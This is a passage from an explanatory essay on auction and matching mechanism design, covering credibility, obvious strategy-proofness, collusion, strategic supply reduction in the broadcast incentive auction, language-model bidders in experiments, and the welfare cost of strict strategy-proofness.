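The first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what it should pay, and the ascending auction is credible because a fake bid might drive away the last real bidder. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the item is worth nothing to the seller, and the last rival has just quit at a price of 6. The seller can sell for 6 or invent another bid and ask for 7. The remaining bidder would accept 7 with probability 3/4, so the fake bid would bring in only 5.25 on average.

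At low prices, however, the seller can profit from fake bids. If the last rival quits at 2, the seller can use fake bids to raise the price to 5, which the remaining bidder accepts with probability 5/8. This earns the seller 3.13 on average, instead of 2. In this example, fake bids stop being profitable once the price reaches 5, which is the best reserve price. As Akbarpour and Li explain, the ascending auction is credible only because it starts at the best reserve. An ascending auction with a lower reserve is still OSP, but its seller can gain from fake bids.

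The seller may also have a reason to cheat if it knows more about some bidders than others. If its records show that one bidder usually has high values, it could secretly set a higher reserve for that bidder. Akbarpour and Li note that strong bidders sometimes hide their identity to avoid this. They also describe a more complicated ascending auction that openly treats bidders differently and remains credible.

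In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) show that when only the seller knows what the item costs it to give up, no sealed-bid auction, not even a first-price auction, can be both credible and as profitable as possible.

In their example, two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. A seller with a cost of 0 should set a reserve of 1 and allow bids of 1 or 1.67, while one with a cost of 0.7 should set a reserve of 2. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the first bidder has offered 1.67. The seller can pretend to the second bidder that its cost is 0.7 and ask for 2. The second bidder accepts half the time, and otherwise the seller takes the first bidder's 1.67. Its average revenue is 1.83, compared with 1.67 if it follows the rules.

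The ascending auction avoids this problem because the seller does better by asking whether the second bidder will beat the first one's price than by committing to a high price for the second bidder. The seller can then let the two compete. Banchio and colleagues also find that a first-price auction becomes credible if the seller must announce its reserve publicly, so a public notice can partly substitute for an ascending auction.

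Akbarpour and Li show that an auctioneer has fewer ways to break the rules undetected when groups of bidders tell each other afterwards what they saw. If everyone in a second-price auction shares their bids, the auctioneer can no longer get away with exaggerating the second-highest one. But bidders who can share information after an auction may also be able to agree on bids beforehand.

### What the requirement rules out

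With exact bidders, a designer may still want OSP as protection against colluding groups or dishonest organisers. But many useful rules have no OSP version.

TTC is one of them. Li's proof needs only three owners. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo each prefer both of the others' houses to their own, and the mechanism has to find out which of the two each owner prefers. Someone must answer first, say Ann, who likes Bob's house best and Cleo's second best.

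- If she answers honestly, Bob and Cleo may turn out to want each other's houses. They then swap, and Ann keeps her own, the worst of the three for her.
- If she lies and names Cleo's house, Cleo may turn out to want hers. They then swap, and Ann gets her second choice.

Ann's best result from lying beats her worst result from telling the truth, so she has no obviously dominant answer. The same argument applies if Bob or Cleo goes first, so no order of questions makes the mechanism obviously strategy-proof.

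Some mechanisms have OSP versions when preferences are restricted. Doi and colleagues cite one for TTC when the houses stand in a line and each person has a least favourite spot and prefers houses further from it. If each person instead has a favourite spot and prefers houses closer to it, a different mechanism, the *crawler*, has an OSP version.

School choice has similar limits. Li cites a result by Ashlagi and Gonczarowski that deferred acceptance has no OSP version for some school priorities. If every school ranks the children in the same order, however, the children can choose in that order, which gives a stable result and makes honesty obviously the best strategy. Real schools often give priority to children who live nearby, so their rankings differ.

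For some group decisions, almost no rules are OSP. *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (Panda and Pramanik, 2026) considers groups that choose a plan for what to do in each possible state of the world. If the rule must pick any plan that everyone likes best, the only OSP rules are dictatorships.

Requiring OSP also makes auctions of several items much less efficient. Suppose a seller runs an ascending auction for item A and then another for item B, and a bidder values each at 10. When the price of A reaches 4, a bidder who stays in might lose both auctions and gain 0, while one who quits might win B for free and gain 10. Staying in is therefore not obviously best, even though each auction is OSP by itself. Ron and Schoepflin (2025), in *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, report that no OSP mechanism always reaches the highest total value in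 this setting, even when a bidder's value for a package is the sum of its values for the items.

A seller can always make a multi-item sale OSP by offering all the items as one bundle in an ascending auction. With m items and n bidders, this achieves at least 1/m or 1/n of the highest possible total value, whichever is larger. The bound holds because the best allocation has at most m winners and at most n winners, and each values its share no more than the bundle's winner values the whole bundle.

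In the licence sale, selling the two licences as a bundle can halve the total value. Suppose the large bidder still values the pair at $2 billion, but the small bidders now value one licence at $2 billion each. The VCG auction gives each small bidder a licence, for a total value of $4 billion, but the seller earns nothing. In an ascending auction for the pair, the price rises to $2 billion, and the winner values the pair at only that amount. A seller might still prefer this outcome for its revenue, and Ausubel and Milgrom consider the VCG auction's low revenue a decisive reason to reject it for most practical uses.

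As Ron and Schoepflin report, Ron proved in 2024 that no OSP mechanism without randomness can guarantee a larger share of the maximum possible welfare than the bundle auction, even when every bidder wants only one item. With ten items and ten bidders, that guarantee is only 10 per cent. This limit arises because the first bidder to answer a useful question has no obviously dominant strategy when the mechanism has no information about the other bidders.

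Ron and Schoepflin show that randomness helps. Before the auction begins, their mechanisms pick by lottery from several sets of rules, all of them OSP. For example, the organiser can use a random sample of bidders to learn about demand and set prices. The table gives the shares of the highest possible total value that these mechanisms guarantee, on average over the lottery.

| Setting | Guarantee achieved | Upper limit for any such mechanism |
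|---|---|---|
| Values for different items add up | 25% | 87.5% |
| Each bidder wants one item | 37% | 87.5% |
| Identical units, each bidder needs a fixed number | 0.25% | 83% |

The gaps between the columns are large, and nobody knows how much better an OSP mechanism could do. The figures are worst-case guarantees, so typical results may be much better. Still, the VCG auction achieves 100 per cent with honest bidders, and in the first two settings the auctioneer can also compute its result quickly.

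Requiring OSP may worsen allocations less when preferences are more complicated. Finding the best allocation can require an impractical amount of communication in these settings, so designers already settle for approximations. Ron and Schoepflin observe that the best known strategy-proof approximations for several such settings are already OSP.

Bidders who use more than one name can also exploit sampling. If sampled bidders can't win anything, a bidder with only one name has no reason to lie when sampled. But a company with one name inside the sample and another outside could report low values under the first to lower the prices it pays under the second.

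Even when bidders have limited reasoning ability, OSP isn't always the designer's best choice. *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* shows that a designer can sometimes do better with a mechanism that is not simple, however the confused participants play. The designer can at least expect bidders who reason exactly to be honest in any strategy-proof mechanism, as long as they act independently and trust the organiser.

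### Deals outside the auction

Li's result about groups assumes that participants interact only through the mechanism. He notes that this rules out one participant paying another or damaging its property after the mechanism ends, both of which real bidders may be able to do.

Suppose two bidders in an ascending auction value the item at 10 and 8. If both bid honestly, the first wins at a price of 8 and gains 2, while the second gets nothing. If the first instead pays the second 4 to quit at once, the first wins for almost nothing and gains about 6 after the payment, the second gains 4, and the seller loses about 8. Any payment between 0 and 8 would benefit both bidders.

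This doesn't contradict Li's theorem, because the second bidder gains nothing in the auction itself. Under the theorem, no group can make every member better off through the auction's results alone, but one member can still share its gain with another.

The ascending auction also makes such deals easy to enforce. If the second bidder breaks the agreement and stays in, the first can keep bidding up to 10, so the second can win only at a loss. In a first-price auction, the first bidder would have to submit a low bid to benefit from the deal. If it bid 1, the second could secretly bid 2, win, and gain 6 instead of the promised 4. So when side payments are possible, an auction that makes honest bidding obviously best for each bidder may be more vulnerable to a cartel than one that encourages everyone to bid below their value.

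When bidders meet repeatedly, they can share gains without paying each other. Suppose the same two bidders face two such auctions in a row. If both bid honestly, the first bidder wins both items at a price of 8 and gains 4 in total. If the first bidder instead quits the first auction at once and its rival quits the second, the first bidder gains about 10 and the rival about 8. The rival loses nothing by keeping the bargain, because it would have lost the second auction anyway. Li notes that a game with dominant strategies typically has none once it is repeated, and that the same is true of obviously dominant strategies.

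### One owner, several stations

A bidder who owns several items can coordinate the bids on them without making a deal with anyone else. In the broadcast incentive auction, the US government used a clock auction to buy back television stations' broadcasting rights. Honest bidding was obviously dominant for an owner with a single station, but many owners had more than one.

*Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with three stations. The government has room to leave one on the air and must buy the other two. The offer starts at 900 and falls at the same rate for all three.

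| Station | Owner | Value of staying on the air |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm 1 | 100 |
| 2 | Firm 2 | 500 |
| 3 | Firm 1 | 300 |

If both firms are honest, station 2 quits when the offer falls to 500. That takes the only free channel, so the government must buy stations 1 and 3 at 500 each. Firm 1 gains 400 on station 1 and 200 on station 3, or 600 in total.

If firm 1 instead withdraws station 3 at the start, that station takes the free channel immediately, and the government must buy stations 1 and 2 at 900 each. Firm 1 gains 800 on station 1 alone, which is 200 more than it earns by being honest. Firm 2 gains 400 without doing anything. The government still gets two stations but pays 1,800 instead of 1,000. The stations that go off the air were worth 600 to their owners instead of 400.

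A separate owner of station 3 would not have withdrawn it, because that would have meant giving up a gain of 200. Firm 1 is willing to withdraw it because the higher price for station 1 more than makes up for that loss. Common ownership has the same effect here as a side payment between separate owners, but it requires no agreement.

Doraszelski and colleagues call this *strategic supply reduction*, the seller's version of the demand reduction that occurs in uniform-price auctions. To estimate its effect, they first valued each eligible station as a business, using data on cash flows and station sales. They then simulated the auction with honest bidding and again with owners of several stations bidding strategically.

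Strategic bidding raised total payments to stations by 13.5 per cent for 84 megahertz of spectrum, the amount the government eventually bought, and by 42.4 per cent for its original target of 126 megahertz. The government paid $10.1 billion. If that included a 13.5 per cent increase, about $1.2 billion of it came from supply reduction.

Owners had to withhold only a few stations to produce these increases. Single-station owners benefited nearly as much as those who withheld stations, so nobody in the industry had much reason to object.

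These estimates come from simulations in which every owner knows what every station is worth. They don't measure how much supply reduction took place in the real auction. The simulations also predict much lower payments than the government made. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of the difference to two simplifications. The simulations assume that all 2,194 eligible stations took part, when only 1,029 did, and they let owners strategise only within limited regions. Both simplifications probably make the estimated effect too small.

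There is some evidence that investors saw the opportunity. After the government announced the auction, private equity firms bought stations, often several in the same local market. They sold 40 per cent of these stations in the auction and another 54 per cent soon afterwards. They usually made substantial profits on the stations they sold in the auction and lost money on those they sold later, as one would expect if they had held some stations back to raise the price of others. But these firms owned only a small fraction of the stations with common owners, so a ban on speculators would have left most of the problem unsolved.

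Doraszelski and colleagues instead propose changing the rules so that an owner of several stations could no longer withdraw only those unlikely to earn much in the auction. In their simulations, this removed 71 to 89 per cent of the increase in payments. The change takes away these owners' cheapest ways to raise the price, though it doesn't make honesty a dominant strategy for them.

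## What do present AI bidders do?

The losses calculated so far assume a bidder that reasons without error. Language models now take part in auction and school-choice experiments, so we can compare them with that ideal. Under a strategy-proof rule, a bidder has to recognise that honesty is best, and recent models do this well in simple auctions. Under a manipulable rule, an error-free bidder would also find the profitable lie, but the evidence on whether language models do so is thinner and more mixed.

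### Sealed bids and rising prices

Zhu and colleagues ran auctions with three bidders, each played by a language model. Each bidder's value for the item was a whole number of dollars from 0 to 49, all equally likely. In one version, the models submitted sealed bids in a second-price auction. In the other, the price rose by 50 cents at a time, and each model decided whether to stay in or leave. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

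| Model | Sealed second-price auction | Ascending auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too low on average in the sealed auction, whereas people tend to bid too high. These averages understate the error because overbids cancel out underbids. Claude's sealed bids, for example, were about $2 above or below its value.

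The ascending auction brought every average closer to zero. Seeing how many rivals remained had helped people in the Berlin experiment, but the models improved without ever learning when rivals left. This doesn't prove that obvious dominance caused the improvement, because the ascending auction also replaces one open-ended choice of a number with a series of yes-or-no questions.

Each model wrote a short plan before acting, and the most common plan for the sealed auction was better suited to a first-price auction. GPT-4o, with a value of $34, wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid $33.90.

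### Advice that helps, and advice that hurts

A designer can't always replace a sealed auction with an ascending one. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tried changing only the text that accompanied the rules, both for the second-price auction and for deferred acceptance (DA) with four students and four schools. The table gives the average size of the bidding error and the share of school pairs that students ranked in the wrong order.

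| Added text | Bidding error | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.20 | 4.2% |
| Sets out what can happen after each action | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| States why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| Asks about the worst case for each bid | $3.07 | – |
| Asks what the other participants will do | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| Asks the student to think one step ahead | – | 7.8% |
| Tells the model to be averse to risk | $4.71 | 18.8% |

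The safety text for auctions stated that a bidder's bid determines whether they win, not what they pay. The safety text for schools stated that a rejection only sends a student's application to the next school on their list. The two helpful auction texts each produced a statistically significant improvement, but both results narrowly miss the usual significance threshold after correction for all twenty auction texts in the study.

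Asking the models to think about other participants made them play worse. Under a strategy-proof rule, nobody needs to predict what others will do, so the instruction only gives a model reasons to depart from an honest report. Telling the models to avoid risk hurt their play even more. Honest bidding is also best for risk-averse bidders, so a company that tells its agent to be careful may just make it bid worse.

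Bids improved after the auction safety text, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point that the bid doesn't set the price. The worst-case text raised the share of plans that discussed a worst case from 2 to 43 per cent but hardly changed the bids.

When a model named an amount in its plan, it nearly always bid close to that amount. But an operator who wants to know whether a change of wording has made an agent bid more honestly has to check the bids themselves.

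### Newer models and an unlucky choice of words

Zhu and colleagues also tested four more capable models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the ordinary rules, these models' sealed bids already missed their values by an average of only 3 cents, so there was nothing left for either helpful text to improve. An independent language model judged that 45 per cent of their plans explained why honest bidding is safe, compared with 2.7 per cent for the four weaker models.

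But one change of wording still caused large errors. The new wording called the highest rival bid the bidder's "price to win" and said that anyone who bid more would win and pay that price. This is the same second-price rule, described in a way that economists developed to help people see that bidding honestly is safe.

Claude Sonnet 5 had been bidding exactly its value. Under the new wording its average error was $8.70, mostly because it mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the equilibrium bid for that format. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 12 cents to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. A strategy-proof rule leads bidders to bid their true value only if they read the rule correctly, and bidders that misread it can make large errors even when they reason well.

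Honesty can also vary between models that bid under identical instructions. In August 2026, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao) tested two of Meta's Llama models in a single-item Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which is the same as a second-price auction. The item was worth 90 to the bidder who valued it most.

| Model | Bids exactly equal to value | Range of bids | Item went to the right bidder |
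|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 30 | 75–100 | 30 of 30 |

The smaller model's errors did no harm here because the rival bids were much lower. With closer competition, the errors could have been costly. A bid of 75 would lose to a rival's 80, and a bid of 100 would beat a rival's 95 at a loss of 5. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that someone who checked only the winner would have seen no difference between the models.

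In an early run, Llama 4 Scout looked less honest than it was because the program that recorded the bids took the first number in each reply, which was sometimes part of the model's numbered reasoning. Albayaydh and Zhao corrected the program and reran the test. The test used only one item, so it did not cover the tricks with packages and false names that make larger VCG auctions vulnerable.

### Applying to schools and employers

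In June 2026, Hoshino and colleagues published the broadest test of matching. They used GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents applied for five places, and every agent knew the mechanism's rules and everyone's preferences and priorities. The researchers ran 100 trials of each combination of model, mechanism, set of preferences and cover story (jobs, high schools or nursery places).

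The study compared the agents with people in two markets where some applicants could gain by lying under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA). EADA undoes the wasteful chains of rejections that occur under deferred acceptance (DA).

| Mechanism | Honest rankings, people | Honest rankings, models |
|---|---|---|
| DA | about 55% | 95% |
| EADA | about 70% | 87% |

Unlike people, the models were more honest under DA than under EADA, as the incentives would suggest.

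But incentives can't fully explain how honest the models were. Top trading cycles (TTC) is strategy-proof, yet Gemini was less honest under it than under EADA, with honesty mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. In a serial dictatorship, the models submitted honest lists 99 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for people in the experiments that Hoshino and colleagues cite. A serial dictatorship is not obviously strategy-proof (OSP) when lists are submitted in advance, so the models did not need OSP to be honest. They seem instead to have struggled with complicated procedures.

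Zhu and colleagues compared DA with a version that is OSP for the priorities they chose. In that version, students say one at a time whether a particular school is their favourite among those left. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered wrongly in 8.2 per cent of informative decisions, Gemma in 1.4 per cent, and the other two models in none. When the four models gave full rankings, they put between 1 and 8 per cent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. These error rates measure different things, so we can't use them to tell whether the OSP version reduced mistakes.

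Hoshino and colleagues' agents often misreported under the Boston mechanism, where profitable lies can be obvious. Those that did usually got a place they liked at least as much as the one they would have got if everyone had been honest. Under EADA, misreporting often led to a worse place, even in the markets where some lies were profitable.

This comparison is imperfect because its baseline is the outcome when everyone is honest, and an agent might do better or worse than that because others lied. A cleaner test would hold the other reports fixed and change only the liar's. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues do this in their benchmark for language-model voters. They score separately how often a model finds a lie that helps it when one exists, and how often it lies when no lie can help.

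Only some applicants in these markets could gain by lying under EADA, so even applicants that always chose their best report might often have been honest. An 87 per cent honesty rate could come from agents that miss most of the lies that would help them, or from agents that lie mainly when it helps. The lies told under EADA had poor results, which suggests that these agents were missing helpful lies and telling ones that didn't help.

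Hoshino and colleagues nevertheless warn that incentive problems too subtle to matter much among people may matter more among agents with greater computing and language skills. They suggest that markets for such agents may need stricter guarantees of strategy-proofness. Their EADA results support this only weakly, since the agents lied less often than people and often lied badly. Their Boston results support it more strongly, but the Boston mechanism already fails the NOM test.

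They also noticed that agents named mechanisms and dominant strategies that the instructions hadn't mentioned. They suggest that designers could encourage honest play by publishing clear explanations of why a mechanism is safe. But models could presumably also learn from published accounts of profitable lies.

The agents were also less honest on average when the cover story was about a job market than when it was about high schools or nurseries, although the rules and preferences were the same. An applicant that optimized exactly would ignore the cover story.

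The mechanisms were still useful. With deferred acceptance (DA), the agents reached a stable matching in at least 86 per cent of trials in every setting. When they instead negotiated in randomly chosen pairs, they reached one in at most 60 per cent of trials in any setting.

### Overbidding that the models missed

The third-price auction is NOM, yet a bidder can gain a lot by bidding above its value, so it is a good test of whether a bidder can find a profitable lie that isn't obvious. Zhu and colleagues recorded how the four weaker models bid under three payment rules. The last row gives the equilibrium for three bidders whose values are drawn uniformly from a range starting at zero.

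| Average bid as a multiple of value | First-price | Second-price | Third-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Equilibrium | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

GPT-4o and Claude each bid the same multiple of their value in the second-price auction as in the third-price auction. Li's theory predicts this for a limited bidder, which can't tell the two auctions apart. GPT-4o bid nearly as high in the first-price auction, though a limited bidder can distinguish that auction from the other two. In all three auctions, most of GPT-4o's plans were to bid a little below its value.

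None of these models came close to exploiting the third-price auction. If two rivals each bid 0.88 of their value, as GPT-4o did on average, an exact bidder that values the item at $20 would bid $40. On average, it would earn about 2.4 times as much as it would by bidding 0.88 of its own value.

Like the parents in Colchester, the weaker models missed the profitable lie but misreported anyway.

### A reasoning model in a first-price auction

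*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares five models with people in seven auction formats. The latest revision, from September 2026, includes GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before each bid. For each format, the paper measures how far bids were from the theoretical benchmark, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. The human figures are approximate because they were reconstructed from published summaries.

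| Auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 14.8% |

In the private-value auctions, each bidder knew what the item was worth to it. In the first-price version, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly two-thirds of its value, which is the equilibrium bid with three bidders. The same bid is best against two rivals who bid their true values. If those values are spread evenly from zero, the chance that a bid of b beats both is proportional to b². For a bidder with value v, the expected gain is therefore proportional to b²(v − b), which is largest when b is two-thirds of v.

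In this auction, GPT-5-mini bids nearly the same amount as the exact bidder would. Adding a golden-ticket clause would make the auction NOM but would not change the calculation behind that bid, so there is little reason to expect the clause to make GPT-5-mini bid its full value.

However, the formula for this equilibrium appears in many textbooks, so GPT-5-mini may have reproduced a memorized formula instead of deriving it. It did much worse in the common-value auctions, where the item was worth the same to everyone but each bidder had only a rough estimate of its value. The highest bidder in such an auction has often overestimated the item's value, a problem known as the *winner's curse*, and a good bidder allows for this by bidding less. GPT-5-mini made only 30 bids in each common-value format, but its errors were far too large for a bidder that calculated its bids exactly.

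In the ascending auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy without working through the individual prices, so Shah and colleagues recorded no bids for it. In a separate test, they repeated sealed auctions and showed bidders the earlier results, but found no meaningful learning. An exact bidder would use those results to improve its estimate of how its rivals bid.

GPT-4o responded to some strategic features of the auction rules. In a marketplace modelled on eBay, its bidders placed 63 per cent of decisive bids in the last period if the auction had a fixed end, but only 7 per cent if late bids extended the auction. Human bidders also bid late more often on eBay, where auctions had a fixed end, than on Amazon's early auction site, where late bids extended them.

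### When the model has a forecast of the rival bids

*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, November 2026) tested a calculation very close to the exact bidder's. It gave six small open models a value, a menu of five or seven possible bids and the estimated chance of winning with each bid. These estimates came from eBay closing prices in one set of tests and from a simulated advertising market in another. The winner would pay its own bid, and the instructions included the formula for expected profit.

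A bidder that values the item at 10 might see a menu like this:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 1.50 |
| 6 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 7 | 60% | 1.80 |
| 8 | 70% | 1.40 |
| 9 | 75% | 0.75 |

The models saw only the first two columns and had to work out that a bid of 6 is best. Khaleti and colleagues scored each choice by its expected profit in other auctions, as a share of the highest expected profit available on the menu. In the eBay tests, random choice scored 71 per cent and an exact calculator scored 98 per cent.

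Without reasoning, the six models scored between 72 and 78 per cent, hardly better than random choice. Five of them also ran with reasoning, under a limit of 4,096 *tokens*, the pieces of words that a model generates one at a time. They usually finished reasoning within that limit, and their scores rose to between 96 and 98 per cent, which closed 91 to 100 per cent of the gap between their scores without reasoning and the calculator's score. For the four models with the best results, the reasoning cost about a cent or less per decision.

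The models did much worse when Khaleti and colleagues made them answer after exactly 768 tokens. They often ran out of space before finishing the list. Some calculated every profit correctly but then didn't choose the most profitable bid. Their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu. These errors cost 7 to 17 per cent of the profit the calculator's bids would have earned.

The models had written down numbers, so a simple program could check whether each bid was consistent with them. Khaleti and colleagues replaced the bids that failed this check with the calculator's choice, which raised the share of the gap the models closed from 42–85 per cent to 84–100 per cent. An operator can therefore learn more from a written calculation than from the short verbal plans that Zhu and colleagues studied.

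The task was easy by design. The models didn't have to estimate their rivals' bids, work out the formula from the rules or search through thousands of possible reports. But the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and most of them chose almost as well as the calculator when they had enough time to reason.

### How far from the exact bidder?

These results suggest that GPT-5-mini is already close to the exact bidder in the simplest private-value auctions, whether or not the best bid is honest. It is much further from the exact bidder in common-value auctions. The agents that Hoshino and colleagues tested were also far from exact under EADA, a complicated matching procedure.

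The EADA result probably understates what current agents could do. Most of the models in these experiments are weak or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-5.2 is among the newer ones, but it ran without reasoning, which can matter a lot. The six small models barely beat random choice without reasoning, but five of them nearly matched a calculator when they used it.

None of these experiments is reported to have let a model use code to compute its best response, either. Each agent in the study by Hoshino and colleagues had only 120 possible rankings and, at least if it assumed that the others would be honest, knew enough to evaluate them all. A short program could run EADA once for each ranking and return the best one. An agent that wrote such a program wouldn't have to work through the procedure in its own reasoning, but it would still have to turn the rules into code correctly. Claude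 Sonnet 5's mistake in the reworded auction shows that an agent might get this wrong.

A program would also need information about the other participants. Hoshino and colleagues gave their agents everyone's preferences, and Khaleti and colleagues told theirs the probability of winning with each bid. Neither experiment tested whether an agent could gather that information itself.

A more demanding test would give a reasoning model unfamiliar rules, a file of past bids and a way to run code. The third-price auction and the uniform-price auction with two units would suit this test, because in each a bidder can profit from a lie that isn't obvious.

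## What does it cost to return to full strategy-proofness?

A designer who expects exact bidders can insist on strategy-proofness again, sometimes without giving anything up. For example, the second-price auction for one item and top trading cycles (TTC) for houses are both efficient, voluntary and strategy-proof. In other settings, designers relaxed strategy-proofness to non-obvious manipulability (NOM) because strategy-proofness ruled out something they wanted, such as proportional shares of a cake or a way to avoid the wasteful rejections of deferred acceptance (DA). Returning to strategy-proofness means giving these up, although the NOM mechanism might not have delivered them with exact participants anyway.

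### One buyer and one seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that trade between two people with private values involves an unavoidable conflict. If the values are independent and either could be the higher, no mechanism has all four of these properties:

- The item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Honesty is each trader's best policy, on average, if the other is honest.
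- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part.
- The trade needs no subsidy.

The second property is weaker than strategy-proofness, so the theorem also rules out many mechanisms that are not strategy-proof.

*On the Optimal Fixed-Price Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2023) gives the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism as an example of the conflict. The buyer pays the value the seller reports, and the seller receives the value the buyer reports, so neither can improve their own price by lying. But if the buyer values the item at 10 and the seller at 4, the buyer pays 4, the seller receives 10, and someone else must supply the other 6.

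If the buyer's payment must equal the seller's receipt, strategy-proofness leaves only a fixed price that each trader can take or leave. As *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) explains, the price can't depend on either trader's report, because the buyer would choose whichever report made it lowest and the seller whichever made it highest. *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (2021) credits the result to Hagerty and Rogerson, whose version also allows a random price. Even if the organiser can keep a surplus, some fixed price always achieves at least as much total welfare, according to *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025).

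A fixed price misses some worthwhile trades. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are both spread evenly between 0 and 10. The best fixed price is 5, which leads to a trade a quarter of the time and an average total gain of 1.25. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average would be 1.67.

*The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the best fixed price achieves at least 73.8 per cent of the highest possible welfare even in the worst case, counting the item's value to a seller who keeps it. Its share of the gains from trade can be much smaller. The worst case is 54 per cent when the possible gains equal the item's average value to the seller, and 26 per cent when they are a hundredth of that value. In the hardest cases, the buyer very occasionally values the item far more than usual. A high price prevents trade when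 the buyer's value is ordinary, and a low price excludes many sellers who could have traded when it is exceptionally high.

### Traders who look at only one extreme

Troyan and Morrill showed that relaxing strategy-proofness to non-obvious manipulability (NOM) doesn't resolve the conflict. Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre examine the two halves of the NOM definition separately in *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade* and get opposite answers.

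If traders compare only worst cases, an efficient and voluntary mechanism needs no subsidy. The traders trade whenever the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The buyer pays the bid, the seller receives the asking price, and the organiser keeps any difference. Suppose values and reports are whole dollars from 0 to 10. Honest traders always gain 0. No lie guarantees the buyer more, because a bid below 10 might meet an asking price of 10 and fail, and a bid of 10 costs at least what the item is worth to the buyer. The same reasoning applies to the seller.

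If traders compare only best cases, no finite subsidy is enough. Archbold and his co-authors measure the subsidy by the most that the seller can receive as a multiple of what the buyer pays. The whole-dollar example shows why every finite multiple fails:

1. A bid of 0 wins the item for free when the seller asks 0. An honest bid must have an equally good best case, so every possible bid must sometimes win for free.
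2. When the buyer pays nothing, any finite multiple of the payment is also nothing. A seller can accept that only if the item is worth nothing to them, so the free win must happen when the seller asks 0.
3. A seller who asks 0 therefore receives nothing, whatever the buyer bids. By asking 10 instead, that seller would receive at least 10 from a buyer who bids 10. The lie has a better best case.

The subsidy is infinite only as a multiple. In dollars, the VCG mechanism never needs more than 10 per trade here.

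The worst-case result is of little use with exact traders, who won't bid or ask their true values when they gain nothing by doing so. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, in one equilibrium the buyer bids 1.67 plus half their value and the seller asks 3.33 plus half theirs. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 3.33. The total gain averages 1.23, slightly less than with a fixed price, and the organiser keeps an average of 0.25 out of that 1.23.

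### Two-sided matching

No stable matching mechanism is strategy-proof for both sides. The earlier market with two students and two schools is enough to prove this. Student s1 prefers school A, s2 prefers B, and each school prefers the student who likes it less. This market has two stable matchings, one that gives both students their first choice and one that gives both schools theirs.

- If the mechanism picks the schools' favourite result, s1 can list only A. The students' favourite is then the only stable result.
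- If the mechanism picks the students' favourite result, school A can list only s2. The schools' favourite is then the only stable result.

A designer can still prevent one side of a matching market from gaining by lying. *A Note on Obvious Manipulations of Quantile Stable Mechanisms* (2025) restates the result that deferred acceptance with doctors proposing is the only stable mechanism that doctors can't manipulate. *Manipulability of stable mechanisms* (Chen, Egesdal and colleagues) shows that a participant has less scope to gain by lying under one stable mechanism than under another exactly when they prefer its results. When participants on one side can each have only one partner, no stable mechanism is less manipulable than another for everyone.

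Even if only the students can lie, no strategy-proof mechanism can give some students a better place than student-proposing deferred acceptance does without giving any student a worse one. *Improving the Deferred Acceptance with Minimal Compromise* (2022) cites this result as the reason efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) must be manipulable.

Ines's lie under EADA, ranking C above B, also works under any mechanism that improves on DA whenever it can. After the lie, DA gives her C and Omar A, and any improvement must let them swap. If she is honest, DA gives her B and no improvement is possible, because Omar wants only Tess's place and Tess already has her first choice.

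*The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice* (Ortega and Klein, 2022) estimates the loss from requiring strategy-proofness by running four mechanisms on the lists of schools that 10,131 students in Budapest submitted in 2015.

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof | Average choice received | Worst choice received | Students with justified envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | Yes | 2.1 | 13th | 0% |
| EADA | No | 2.0 | 13th | 26% |
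| TTC | Yes | 1.9 | 14th | 45% |
| Rank-minimising | No | 1.5 | 6th | 46% |

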